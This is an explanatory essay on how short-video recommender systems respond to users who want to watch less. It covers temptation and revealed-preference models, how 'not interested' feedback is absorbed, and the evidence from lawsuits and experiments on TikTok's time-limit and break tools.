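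Of the viewers who had bought the smallest package of tokens, 69.3% bought more when they next had to decide, and the pattern was the same however many episodes they had already seen. Many kept buying small packages. This is hard to explain as viewers cautiously trying an unfamiliar series and then discovering that they liked it. Such viewers would buy more tokens without any lapse of self-control, but they would have good reason to choose a larger package.

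Bao explains the pattern by assuming that temptation affects only the next few minutes. Suppose each minute of viewing is worth 1 less to someone than her best alternative, but temptation makes each of the next two minutes seem worth 2 more than it is. She plans to watch for two minutes and stop, because the third minute still looks like a loss. Once she has watched the first, the second and third minutes are the tempting ones, so she again plans to watch two more. The same thing happens after every minute, so she keeps watching. She would turn down a 12-minute video, because its first two minutes would seem worth 1 each and the other ten −1 each, for a total of −8.

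All three versions of the paper report that viewers watched 82% more than they intended, but their estimates of how long this temptation lasts differ. The estimate was 4.7 minutes on average in the April 2025 version and 6.6 minutes in Bao's September 2025 version. The abstract of the latest version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), gives 11.2 minutes. The model also assumes that viewers do not foresee their own temptation, and unlike a free feed, the drama has a plot and costs money.

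### Revealed preference

A company that ranks videos by watch time assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate how this assumption can fail with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would move it out of reach.

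The economist Amartya Sen criticised revealed preference on similar grounds in the 1970s. The philosopher Étienne Brown illustrates Sen's point with an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette and cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned treat or is ashamed of having bought another pack. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the criticism to a user who skips one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. The log contains the same twelve seconds whether she wants more like it, thinks such videos waste her time although this one caught her eye, watched it because she hated it, or looked up to talk to her spouse.

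More data can rule out some of these interpretations. Someone who talks to her spouse during one video will not do so during every video of the same kind, so accidental pauses average out. But if she is regularly drawn to videos that she considers a waste of time, each one she watches adds to the apparent evidence that she wants them.

### A model of wanted and unwanted viewing

Kleinberg and colleagues model this conflict as two decision-makers inside one user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item just shown. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2, which is reflective and plans ahead, decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.

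While system 2 wants to continue, each item is worth v on average. The time an item takes would have been worth W if the user had spent it on something else. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives a net benefit of v − W. When it has had enough, the user can leave at once only if the last item did not appeal to system 1. She watches at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. These probabilities add up to p/(1 − p) unwanted items, each of which costs her W. Therefore

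session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let q be 0.9, v 1.5 and W 1. System 2 then wants to watch ten items, for a total net benefit of 5. The table shows what happens as the items become harder to resist but no more valuable.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
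| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the session by 27%, to 14 items, and removes three quarters of the benefit. The company could also reach 14 items by making the videos better. If p stayed at 0.5 but q rose to about 0.923, system 2 would want 13 items instead of 10. The session would then last 14 items, but the net benefit would rise to 5.5. The company cannot tell from average session length alone which of these changes it has made.

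A far-sighted user opens the app as long as she expects a positive net benefit from the whole session, including the items she expects to watch against her own plan. In this example, a company that kept raising p would see her sessions lengthen until p exceeded 5/6, when she would quit and her viewing would drop from 15 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

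The last row of the table can therefore apply only to someone who does not foresee how long she will stay. If she expects p to be 0.5 when it is really 0.9, she opens the app expecting a benefit of 4 and loses 4. How common this is depends on how well people predict their own use. In the American experiment, Allcott and colleagues reminded participants of their recent use and then asked them to predict their use over the next three weeks. The control group's predictions were too low by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This small average error suggests that many people who overuse these apps know roughly how much they will use them.

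In the model, retention is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. A far-sighted user comes back as long as the net benefit is positive, so her return does not show whether that benefit has fallen from 4 to 1. Retention is more informative across many users, because some have better alternatives than others. Someone whose time is worth 1.2 per item elsewhere, instead of 1, quits once p exceeds about 0.71. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for changes that lengthen the sessions of people who stay but reduce the number of people who come. However, if users misjudge themselves, even this sign appears late.

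### When more viewing does mean more benefit

The company in this model wants to maximise the user's net benefit, but it can observe only her behaviour, so it maximises session length instead. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out profit to show that the problem would arise without it. Even a browser plug-in that reordered the feed on the user's behalf would have the same problem if it learned only from what she watched. The model therefore doesn't estimate how much harm comes from the pursuit of advertising revenue, and it gives no reason to trust a feed just because the people who run it mean well.

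In the model, long sessions can also be good for users, just as guests are usually glad when a host refills the salad bowl. If no item is very hard to resist and all items have about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit.

Content that is harder to resist may also be better. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1, while q and W stay the same. The net benefit then grows from 5 to a peak of about 9.7 when p is 0.68, before falling to zero when p is about 0.93. Session length rises throughout, from 10 items to about 12 at the peak and about 24 when the net benefit reaches zero. A company that lengthened sessions from 10 items to 12 would have helped its users, but lengthening them further to 24 would remove both that gain and the original net benefit of 5.

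Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. Someone who wants to learn how to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos because no short one explains it. She wants each video, but one good video would have served her better.

### Hesitation and tolerance

In the model, the user stays after she has had enough only because the last item appealed to her impulses. People also keep watching videos that no longer appeal to them. Zou and colleagues, whose experiment in China raised next-day return while reducing viewing time, call this tolerance. They distinguish it from hesitation, in which someone is still unsure whether an item interests her. In their first survey, 94% of 5,556 respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation, and 88% agreed that watching a much smaller share of a video than usual suggests a lack of real interest.

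Zou and colleagues used that sign to look for tolerance in Kuaishou's published logs. They counted a view as tolerance if the user watched a smaller share of the video than their own average. In two samples of about 26,000 users each, people with more tolerance in one week were more likely to watch fewer videos in the next. People losing interest in an app for some other reason may also abandon its videos sooner, so the correlation does not show that tolerance drove them away. The measure is also broad, because it includes videos that someone dropped after two seconds without regret, and everyone whose viewing varies will watch some videos for less than their average.

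Their live experiment gives better evidence, because it changed how the system learned. One version counted tolerated videos as negative examples, and another treated them as weak positive examples, with less weight the further the viewing fell below the user's average. With the second version, next-day return rose by 0.15% and time on the platform rose by 0.03% in one group, while in the other return rose by 0.58% and time fell by 1.77%. Across both versions, return rose in all four groups and time fell in three. The daily figures are noisy, but the overall pattern fits the idea that users had not valued some of the lost time.

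The experiment used a page of thumbnails, where viewers tap to choose a video. A feed that starts each video automatically has no such tap to distinguish viewers who were disappointed by a video from those who were never interested in it.

### Whether a stated wish deserves priority

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are for things, from second-order desires, which are about what to want. The lunchtime user wants to see how the next car-park argument ends, but also wants not to be drawn in by such clips. Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires by design, because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. On this account, people are most authentically themselves when they act on desires they endorse.

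The main objection is that a stated wish may be an aspiration rather than a truer preference. Someone who says she would like to watch less may be describing the person she hopes to become, or giving the answer that sounds responsible. Brown accepts that the account is aspirational, since it identifies people with their second-order desires even when those desires fail to guide what they do. Viewing data could not confirm or refute that view. Brown also accepts the psychological finding that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. A survey asking people whether they use their phones too much might therefore create some of the dissatisfaction it records. Brown replies that a desire formed this way can still suit a person well or badly, so self-knowledge still matters. That answers the charge that such desires are arbitrary, but it does not show that they should override what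 someone enjoys watching.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences, and this assumption matters a great deal to their results. In the 19-item session, each of the nine extra items lowers the session's value by 1 and brings no benefit. If system 1's pleasure also counted, and was worth 1 per item, it would offset that loss, and the session would be worth +5 instead of −4. A critic could say that system 2 is too strict, and that the extra viewing is rest after a hard day.

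The American experiment does not settle which of these views is right, but it makes it harder to dismiss stated wishes as empty talk. People were willing to give up money for limits and kept them for 12 weeks. The bonus and the limits also had more positive effects on survey measures of addiction and well-being among people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut back, so their stated wishes helped to predict who would later report a benefit.

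However, the benefits were modest. The bonus raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people reported better concentration and less distraction. Neither the bonus nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. These results can be cited to support either the view that the wish to use a phone less is mostly about self-image or the view that people want the time to concentrate on other things.

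A system can also give priority to a stated wish without enforcing it rigidly. Allcott and colleagues warn that a commitment nobody can relax may hold people to choices they later regret. Under the test they propose, a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds of feature increase viewing, so either could explain the lunchtime user's hour of kitchen renovations. The feature would count as merely engaging if, the next morning, she would choose to spend another evening the same way.

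## How a request to see less can end in more viewing

The lunchtime user pressed "not interested" on a video of a car-park argument but still watched for an hour that evening, so the request did not reduce her viewing. A system absorbs a request for less if it processes the request and total use stays the same or rises. This can happen in at least five ways. Companies have reported three in working feeds, one follows from published designs, and one is still hypothetical.

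The button can still reduce how much of a topic she sees, as Kaplan and colleagues found on TikTok. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found the same on YouTube in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. But a feed with fewer arguments in it can keep her watching for just as long.

### A request that counts for too little

Suppose a system ranks videos by expected seconds of viewing, minus a penalty for the expected number of "not interested" presses. It expects 30 seconds from video A, with a 10% chance of a press, and 20 seconds from video B, with a 2% chance. If one press costs c seconds, then

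score(A) = 30 − 0.10c

score(B) = 20 − 0.02c

A leads by 10 − 0.08c, so it wins unless a press costs more than 10/0.08 = 125 seconds.

If c is 50, A leads B by 25 to 19. The user then presses the button on a video much like A, and the system raises its estimate for A from 10% to 18%. A's score falls to 21, but it still ranks first, so she sees it next anyway. The estimate would have to exceed 22% for B to overtake A.

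Real presses are much rarer than in this example. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examines logs from about 27,000 Kuaishou users who watched some 32 million videos, or roughly 1,200 each. Only about 29% of them gave negative feedback on any video. If the two chances in the example were a hundred times smaller, at 0.1% and 0.02%, the penalty for a press would have to exceed 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours, for B to score higher. A penalty that looks severe may therefore have little effect unless the company sets it high enough to account for how rarely people press.

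X's weights seem to allow for this. Social Media Today reports a weight of −43 for "Not interested", and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on X's published code, reports a weight of 0.004 for each second spent on a post. With those weights, a press that was certain to happen would cancel 10,750 seconds of viewing. B would easily win the original example, but A would still narrowly win the version with rarer presses. This arithmetic ignores the many other responses that X predicts.

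A press can also affect the predictions too little. Models tend to overlook a few negative responses in a long history of positive ones, according to *CoNRec* (2026). The formulas are public, but the platforms have not reported how often a press fails to change the order of videos, so this explanation is inferred from known designs.

### A request that covers too little

The system receives a request to see less as a response to one video. The user may object to that clip, its creator, car-park arguments or shouting in general, and the system has to guess which. Current systems typically remove the disliked item permanently, as *CoNRec* notes, but they need another rule for similar items. If that rule covers only the video or its channel, the feed can still show similar arguments from other accounts.

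Interpreting a button press too broadly would also be a mistake. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese photo- and video-sharing apps such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. One pointed out that someone may enjoy fashion and still dislike many fashion posts. Another used the button less after finding that it stopped closely related posts but not loosely related ones.

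Meta has documented a narrow interpretation of requests to see less of a topic on Instagram. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Your Algorithm, a screen that lists the interests Instagram has inferred in plain language and lets the user add or remove them. When someone removed an interest, such as reality TV, a filter blocked videos based on the cluster Meta had assigned them to, so similar videos in other clusters could still get through.

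In a randomised test, Meta also demoted videos that resembled the removed interest. Compared with the filter alone, this reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days.

### Google's loss for unwanted items

Better engineering can make a button press have more effect. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) reported in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* how Google did this on a short-form platform with billions of users, by changing a model that retrieves candidates for ranking. Such models usually learn only from positive responses and leave dislikes to later stages.

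The model condenses a user's history into an embedding, s, and gives each item y a probability p(y | s) of being the right one to recommend. Ordinary training minimises −log p for items with a positive response, which pushes p up. Google added a loss for unwanted items, −log(1 − p), which training minimises by pushing p down. The full loss is

L = − Σ r · log p − Σ w · log(1 − p)

where the first sum covers items with positive responses, the second covers items that users disliked or skipped, and r and w are weights.

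It would be simpler to keep the original loss and give unwanted items a negative weight, but a single dislike could then destabilise training. The slope of log p is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, and most items in an enormous catalogue have a tiny p. When p is one in a million, the slope of log p is a million, while the slope of log(1 − p) has a size of about 1.

Google tested the change on live users, on the platform's home page and in its immersive feed.

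| Model learned from | Tested on | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes | Home page | Dislike rate −2.44%; repeated dislikes of the same creator −9.60%; viewers −0.14% |
| Dislikes | Immersive feed | Dislike rate −1.10%; repeated dislikes of the same creator −7.10%; unsatisfied consumption −0.35%; satisfied consumption unchanged |
| Skips | Immersive feed | Enjoyment +0.40%; repeated skips of the same creator −1.44%; daily users active for at least an hour +0.61% |

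The effect came from training on dislikes. When the model received dislikes only as part of the user's history, the dislike rate on the home page fell by 0.34%, which was not statistically significant.

These tests could not show how strongly the system reacts to one dislike, because someone who dislikes a video tends to behave differently in other ways. The researchers therefore ran 2,000 simulations. Each simulated user responded at random to a series of recommendations, and at the 50th item the simulation split into two branches. The user watched the item for the same long time in both, but in one branch also disliked it. Nothing else differed, so any difference in the next recommendations came from the dislike.

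A model without dislike data did not change its recommendations after a user disliked a video. Adding dislikes to the model's inputs reduced the share of next recommendations from the disliked video's content cluster by 22.7%. Also training the model on dislikes reduced that share by 60.8%, and the share from the same creator by 64.1%.

The simulated effect is far larger than the 2.44% fall in the live dislike rate because the simulation covers one model's next recommendations after a dislike, while the live figure covers everything on the home page, where later stages were already acting on dislikes. The simulation also stops after one step, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

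The choice of metrics matters as much as the loss function. Training on dislikes reduced viewing that Google's model classed as unsatisfying and left satisfying viewing unchanged, which is close to what a user who wants to watch less might hope for. Training on skips, however, increased the number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the platform. Wang and colleagues at Google list this increase among the benefits, but they report no measure of whether those people had wanted to spend that long there.

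### A better topic in place of the disliked one

A request to see less of something can work as intended and still lengthen a session. For example, when a user presses "not interested" on videos of arguments, the system correctly records that she dislikes them and replaces them with videos she is more likely to watch.

Suppose a fifth of the videos in a user's feed show arguments, and she leaves after 10% of those but only 3% of the others. Her overall chance of leaving after a video is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 4.4%, so she watches about 23 videos per session on average. If she reports that she dislikes the arguments and the system replaces them all with videos of the other sort, her chance of leaving falls to 3% and her average session grows by almost half, to about 33 videos.

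Kuaishou observed the same pattern, though on a much smaller scale, in a week-long live test. In *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, Pan, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave a ranking model a record of how each user had responded to past videos, including those they had left within three seconds. Users pressed "reduce similar videos" 0.251% less often, while time in the app rose by about 0.15% and the number of active users by 0.055%. Among newly registered users, time in the app was down 0.029% on the first day but up 0.282% on the last. Users also gave slightly more favourable answers to a satisfaction questionnaire.

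The comparison model had none of the record, including which videos people had watched for longer than most other viewers did. The positive signals may therefore have contributed as much to the extra viewing as the skips did. The averages also do not show what happened to people who wanted to use Kuaishou less. They do show that a system can learn from negative responses and receive fewer complaints while its viewing time rises.

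Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) presented the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons as a way to make its AI systems smarter. One user interviewed by Li and colleagues described marking repetitive posts as "not interested" to get a more varied feed, and said this encourages people to spend more time on the platform.

### A wish that becomes a topic

The lunchtime user, annoyed with herself, might watch a whole video about deleting social media apps and then search for another. The system would record a long watch time and a search, and her feed would begin to offer advice on phone habits, confessions from former heavy users and reviews of phones without a browser. If she watched these too, her session would get longer. The system would recommend these videos the same way it recommends any other topic, unlike the break videos that some apps insert on purpose.

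This scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have observed similar steps with other topics. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared scripted viewers who left every video after three seconds with others who watched for longer when a video matched an assigned topic, such as the war in Ukraine. The second group's feed stayed closer to the topic through 50 successive recommendations.

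People also watch things they do not count as interests. Guo and colleagues report that 393 users reviewed the interests Instagram had inferred for them and rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% (roughly one in twenty of all those shown) reflected content they had viewed without being personally interested in it. Searches can mislead in the same way. One Chinese user looked up exam centres and then received posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which made her anxious.

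Putting a wish to watch less into words might not help. Instagram's Your Algorithm feature lets people type in an interest and uses the words to find matching videos. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the new interests they added. If someone typed "spending less time on my phone" and the feature accepted it, the system that Guo and colleagues describe would search for videos on that topic.

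### A request that fades

Facebook's "Show less" button temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Similar posts become less common but can later return.

A request can also fade without an expiry date, because newer viewing dilutes it. Suppose each video a user watches reduces the weight of all earlier signals by 0.1%, an invented rate. At 332 videos a day, the average among the TikTok users Masood and colleagues studied, the request keeps 72% of its weight after one day and 10% after a week. If a user who asked for fewer arguments still gets a few and watches them, those watch times also count as new evidence that she likes arguments. The actual rate of decay in any particular feed has to be inferred.

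Engineers have good reason to let old signals fade, because a system that kept them indefinitely would keep treating past interests as current. One interviewed user had searched repeatedly for a volleyball anime and then moved on to another series, but the app kept flooding her feed with the first. Of the inferred interests that Instagram users rejected, 29% had been passing ones.

But a deliberate request does not have to fade as fast as a passing interest. Instagram stores removed interests separately from inferred ones and keeps them until the user changes them, whatever she watches. Even there, a stored request does not keep out every similar video, as shown in the test of the cluster filter.

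### Why none of this requires intent

All five routes can arise in a system that maximises something like

reward = seconds watched + value of other positive responses − c × presses

Suppose the user wants to stop after 30 minutes. If each second of viewing earns one point, a 30-minute session earns 1,800 points and a 60-minute session earns 3,600, so the system favours whatever leads to the longer one. If engineers subtract two points for every second beyond her limit, the longer session earns 3,600 − 2 × 1,800 = 0, and the system scores higher when she stops on time. The objectives that companies have published contain no such penalty, so they count the extra 30 minutes the same as the 30 she wanted to watch.

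The model can work against her wish without understanding it. It predicts responses and sorts videos with the same calculation it would use for a user who was happy to stay, and nothing in that calculation represents her plan to leave.

Longer viewing after a request for less is therefore not evidence that anyone meant to defeat the request, but it doesn't clear the company of responsibility either. People choose the objective, read the test results and decide which version to release, and engineers at both Kuaishou and Google listed heavier use among the improvements.

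### How users steer their feeds on purpose

Many users know that the system learns from their behaviour, and they change what they do to influence it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 100 American users of social media, streaming and music services. Sixty-eight said they had at some time interacted with an item on purpose to see more like it, and 62 said they had avoided interacting to see less. The sample was small and came from a website for paid survey participants, who were asked whether they had ever done these things, not how well they worked.

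*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) found the same habit in people's behaviour, using an experiment in which 750 people listened to songs on a specially built music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personalised recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjusted their behaviour in this way on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

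Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of video and photo apps about how they influence their feeds. Of these, 21 had marked posts as "not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them, and 19 had searched for something to change their feed. One lingered on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, rather than badminton, an interest the app had already detected. Several preferred swiping to the button because it was quicker, and one avoided the button for fear of keeping the post from people who needed it. Most participants were aged 18 to 25, and their reports of what worked are impressions rather than measurements.

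Deliberate steering gives users more control than the five routes suggest, because someone who finds that the button has little effect can also avoid watching videos on a topic. But it makes the log harder to interpret. A person who quickly skips a video she would have enjoyed, hoping for more variety, leaves the same record as a person who disliked it. Steering also takes place inside the app, so every search and swipe adds to the user's time there. These methods change the mix of topics, so a user who steers well may end up with a feed that she finds harder to leave.

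Twelve of the interviewed users had stopped using an app or switched to another when the feed became repetitive or no longer suited them. One of them saw fewer AI videos when he returned. Three users had turned off personalisation, either to protect their privacy or to avoid becoming addicted. One who had done it for privacy found that his use dropped sharply because the posts no longer appealed to him. All three later turned personalisation back on.

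## Time limits and break reminders

Steering a feed changes what it shows. A user who wants to spend less time on an app can say so more directly by setting a daily limit or turning on break reminders. TikTok offers several such tools, and lawsuits by American states have made public some of its own tests of them.

### What the settings do

TikTok sets a default daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), from its lawsuit against the company, describes the prompt a teenager sees when she reaches the limit. It shows how long she has watched and asks whether she is ready to close the app. To carry on, she enters the passcode 1234, which the prompt displays. The only button reads "Return to TikTok", and the prompt does not appear again that day. She can choose a limit between 40 minutes and two hours, or switch the limit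 off. According to TikTok's guide for families (2025), teenagers who opt out and then spend more than 100 minutes on the app in a day get a prompt to set a limit.

Suppose the lunchtime user had set a 40-minute limit of this kind. After watching for half an hour at lunch, she would have seen the prompt ten minutes into her evening session. She could then have typed four digits and watched for the remaining 50 minutes without interruption.

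A break reminder appears after a long stretch of continuous viewing, whatever the day's total. At night, a setting called Sleep Hours mutes notifications and offers a guided meditation. TikTok also stops sending push notifications at 9 pm to users aged 13 to 15, and at 10 pm to those aged 16 and 17.

Muting notifications can prevent a session from starting, while a limit or break reminder can only shorten one. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, reviews company documents from the American lawsuits. According to one of them, an internal Instagram presentation, notifications triggered 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 am. Muting would not necessarily prevent all of those sessions, because some of the teenagers might have opened the app anyway.

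According to Massachusetts and TikTok, the daily limit determines when a message appears in the app, and a user who dismisses the message returns to her feed. Their descriptions do not establish whether the limit is also an input to TikTok's ranking model.

Giving the model a user's time limit would not be enough to help her stop. If the model still maximised watch time, it might learn that people with a 40-minute limit often leave at the 40th minute, and show them its most gripping videos just before then. The company would also have to change the objective to penalise time beyond her limit.

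### TikTok's test of the 60-minute prompt

In TikTok's test, the 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a fall of 1.4%. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported these figures from internal material in the complaint Kentucky filed against TikTok in October 2024. Kentucky had blacked out the material, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found that they could copy and paste the hidden text. A judge sealed the complaint after the station published excerpts.

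The prompt had little effect even on the teenagers who saw it. The average reduction can understate that effect because it includes people who never reach the prompt, such as someone who watches for 20 minutes. But according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, TikTok knew that roughly 40% of teenagers spent more than two hours a day on the app. Even if the whole reduction had come from them, it would have been less than four minutes each.

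TikTok had three measures of success for the tool, and reducing teenagers' time on the app was not among them, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The company planned to reconsider the design if use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day.

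The actual reduction was far smaller than TikTok had expected and approved, according to the passage of Kentucky's filing that Louisville Public Media (2024) published. The company could therefore have made the prompt several times as effective without exceeding the reduction it had approved. Kentucky alleges that TikTok did not revisit the design.

In TikTok's research, users had already said the prompt was easy to bypass and asked for harder passcodes and a wait before they could continue watching. Massachusetts alleges that TikTok rejected user-chosen passcodes because they would create too much "friction" and test people's memory. The stricter limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced use by 22 minutes a day, although those participants were adults who had chosen their own limits.

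TikTok's spokesman Alex Haurek told Allyn and colleagues that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". State lawyers did select the quotations to support their case, so readers should be cautious about inferring what individual employees meant, but that selection alone does not cast doubt on the test result.

### Later disclosures

Chapman and Steinberg cite a later, larger figure from a report by an expert witness for the plaintiffs. According to the report, TikTok's screen-time tools reduced minors' use in tests by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. The two figures may differ because they come from different tools, groups of users or periods. If the larger one is right, the tools had a modest effect rather than almost none.

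According to the same expert report, 77% to 91% of users had the daily limit reminder switched on from January 2024 to January 2025, while about 1.5% had screen-time breaks on and 0.7% to 1.8% had sleep reminders on. Meta likewise predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break feature.

Low use of break reminders doesn't show that few people want a break. In TikTok's research, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more tools for managing their time, depending on the expert's account, but only 37% knew that such tools existed. Another expert counted seven steps to change the settings. Most people leave defaults unchanged, so the high figure for the daily limit doesn't show that they wanted it either.

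No jury has yet weighed this evidence against TikTok. The company settled before a 2026 trial in Los Angeles, where a jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to be addictive to young users. NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) reports that TikTok later settled with a Kentucky school district for $8 million and with Alabama for $100 million. TikTok spokesman Nathaniel Brown said lawyers had cherry-picked the material in that story to rewrite the company's history.

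### Reminders in the form of videos

TikTok delivers some break reminders as videos in the feed. Chew Shou Zi, the company's chief executive, said in 2023 that when people watch for too long, TikTok sends them a video telling them to get off the platform, and that it does so sooner late at night.

The reminder is easy to ignore because the swipe that dismisses an ordinary video also dismisses the reminder and brings up the next video. To follow its advice, a user has to stop swiping and close the app. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, TikTok's researchers concluded that the break videos looked too much like other TikTok content and were easy to skip. Chapman and Steinberg report that an undated internal study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them. The figure does not measure how many people stopped using the app, since someone could close it after two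 seconds of a reminder, but TikTok's researchers took it to mean that most users did not stop.

TikTok added the guided meditation in 2025. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, described it as purportedly meant to get teenagers to scroll less. A user who follows the meditation has stopped scrolling but is still using TikTok. When a user wants to leave, both features thus offer something else to do on the app.

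This does not show that TikTok built these features to keep people on the app. A reminder has to appear where the user is looking, and a few minutes of meditation might help someone put the phone down for the night. If people go to sleep afterwards, the meditation has helped them leave, but if they return to the feed, it has only added to their time on the app.

A senior public policy director said internally that the break videos made a good talking point with policymakers but were "not altogether effective".

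### The European Commission's preliminary finding

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok's time tools under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that the tools do not seem to help users reduce and control their use, because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. Parental controls may also fail, since parents need time and skill to set them up.

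The Commission based these views on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, and on scientific research and interviews with experts. These preliminary findings do not decide the case. TikTok had cited the same kinds of tools in its defence when it responded to the Kentucky disclosures, saying it had "robust safeguards" and had voluntarily introduced default screen-time limits.

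The Commission considers that TikTok should disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. Adapting the recommender would change what the feed shows a user who keeps watching, which a reminder does not do.

### An experiment with stronger friction

If prompts fail because they are easy to dismiss, an interruption that grows harder to ignore might work better. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested this idea with 104 adults in the United States and Britain, who installed an Android app for seven days. The app detected when someone had scrolled for 15 minutes without a break on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts. It then chose one of three interventions at random:

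- a pop-up, modelled on those of TikTok and Instagram, that suggested a break and had a "Dismiss" button
- vibrations that grew stronger and more frequent
- dark spots that gradually covered the screen

The vibrations and spots reached full strength after three and a half minutes. The analysis covered 1,294 interventions. The median time until people stopped scrolling was 7 seconds with the pop-up, 28 seconds with the vibrations and 56 seconds with the spots. The difference between the pop-up and the spots was clear, but the difference between the pop-up and the vibrations was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

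The order is partly due to the designs. A pop-up is visible at once, while 90% of the spots appeared in the last 30 seconds, long after the typical participant had stopped. Participants with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibrations, perhaps because they needed a plain signal. Those with high self-control responded about equally well to both.

The experiment cannot show how much scrolling any of the three interventions prevented, because every group received one and some people would have stopped after 15 minutes anyway. The pop-up was the baseline for comparison with the other two, so its seven-second result does not show that such prompts reduce use. A prompt of the same kind hardly changed teenagers' use in TikTok's test. Participants also had a reason to stop, because they earned 50 pence for each questionnaire they completed and the questionnaire appeared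 only after they stopped.

A user can also stop quickly when reminded without watching less over the day. Suppose she stops at 15 minutes because of a pop-up, when she would otherwise have watched for another 10. If she opens the app an hour later and watches for 10 minutes longer than she would have, her total is unchanged. The pop-up would seem effective if researchers measured only how quickly she stopped, even though the app had absorbed her wish to watch less.

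Meinhardt and colleagues recorded when people next scrolled for long enough to trigger an intervention. In 13.7% of cases, people had resumed within five minutes, and the rate was similar for all three designs. The median gap was 4.3 hours after a pop-up, 3.3 after the spots and 3.2 after the vibrations. The app did not record sessions shorter than 15 minutes, so people may have returned for shorter visits. The study therefore cannot show whether total use fell, and a week is too short to show whether people would learn to ignore the interruptions.

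### How product tests can favour weak tools

Companies usually test a new feature on some users before releasing it to everyone, and set limits, called guardrails, on how far it may worsen other measures. If one guardrail limits how far time on the app may drop, a tool that reduces that time as intended can fail the test for that reason.

The average reduction depends on how many people use a tool and how much it changes their behaviour. This invented example uses a 5% guardrail and assumes that each tool's users would otherwise watch as much as everyone else.

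| Tool | Share of users | Reduction in their use | Average reduction | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that is easy to dismiss, on by default | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | Yes |
| Strict lock, hidden in the settings | 2% | 50% | 1% | Yes |
| Strict lock, on by default | 80% | 50% | 40% | No |

Under the guardrail, a tool can be widely used or greatly reduce each user's viewing, but not both. Managers may sincerely want to help users and still reject the designs that would help most, because the rule requires it.

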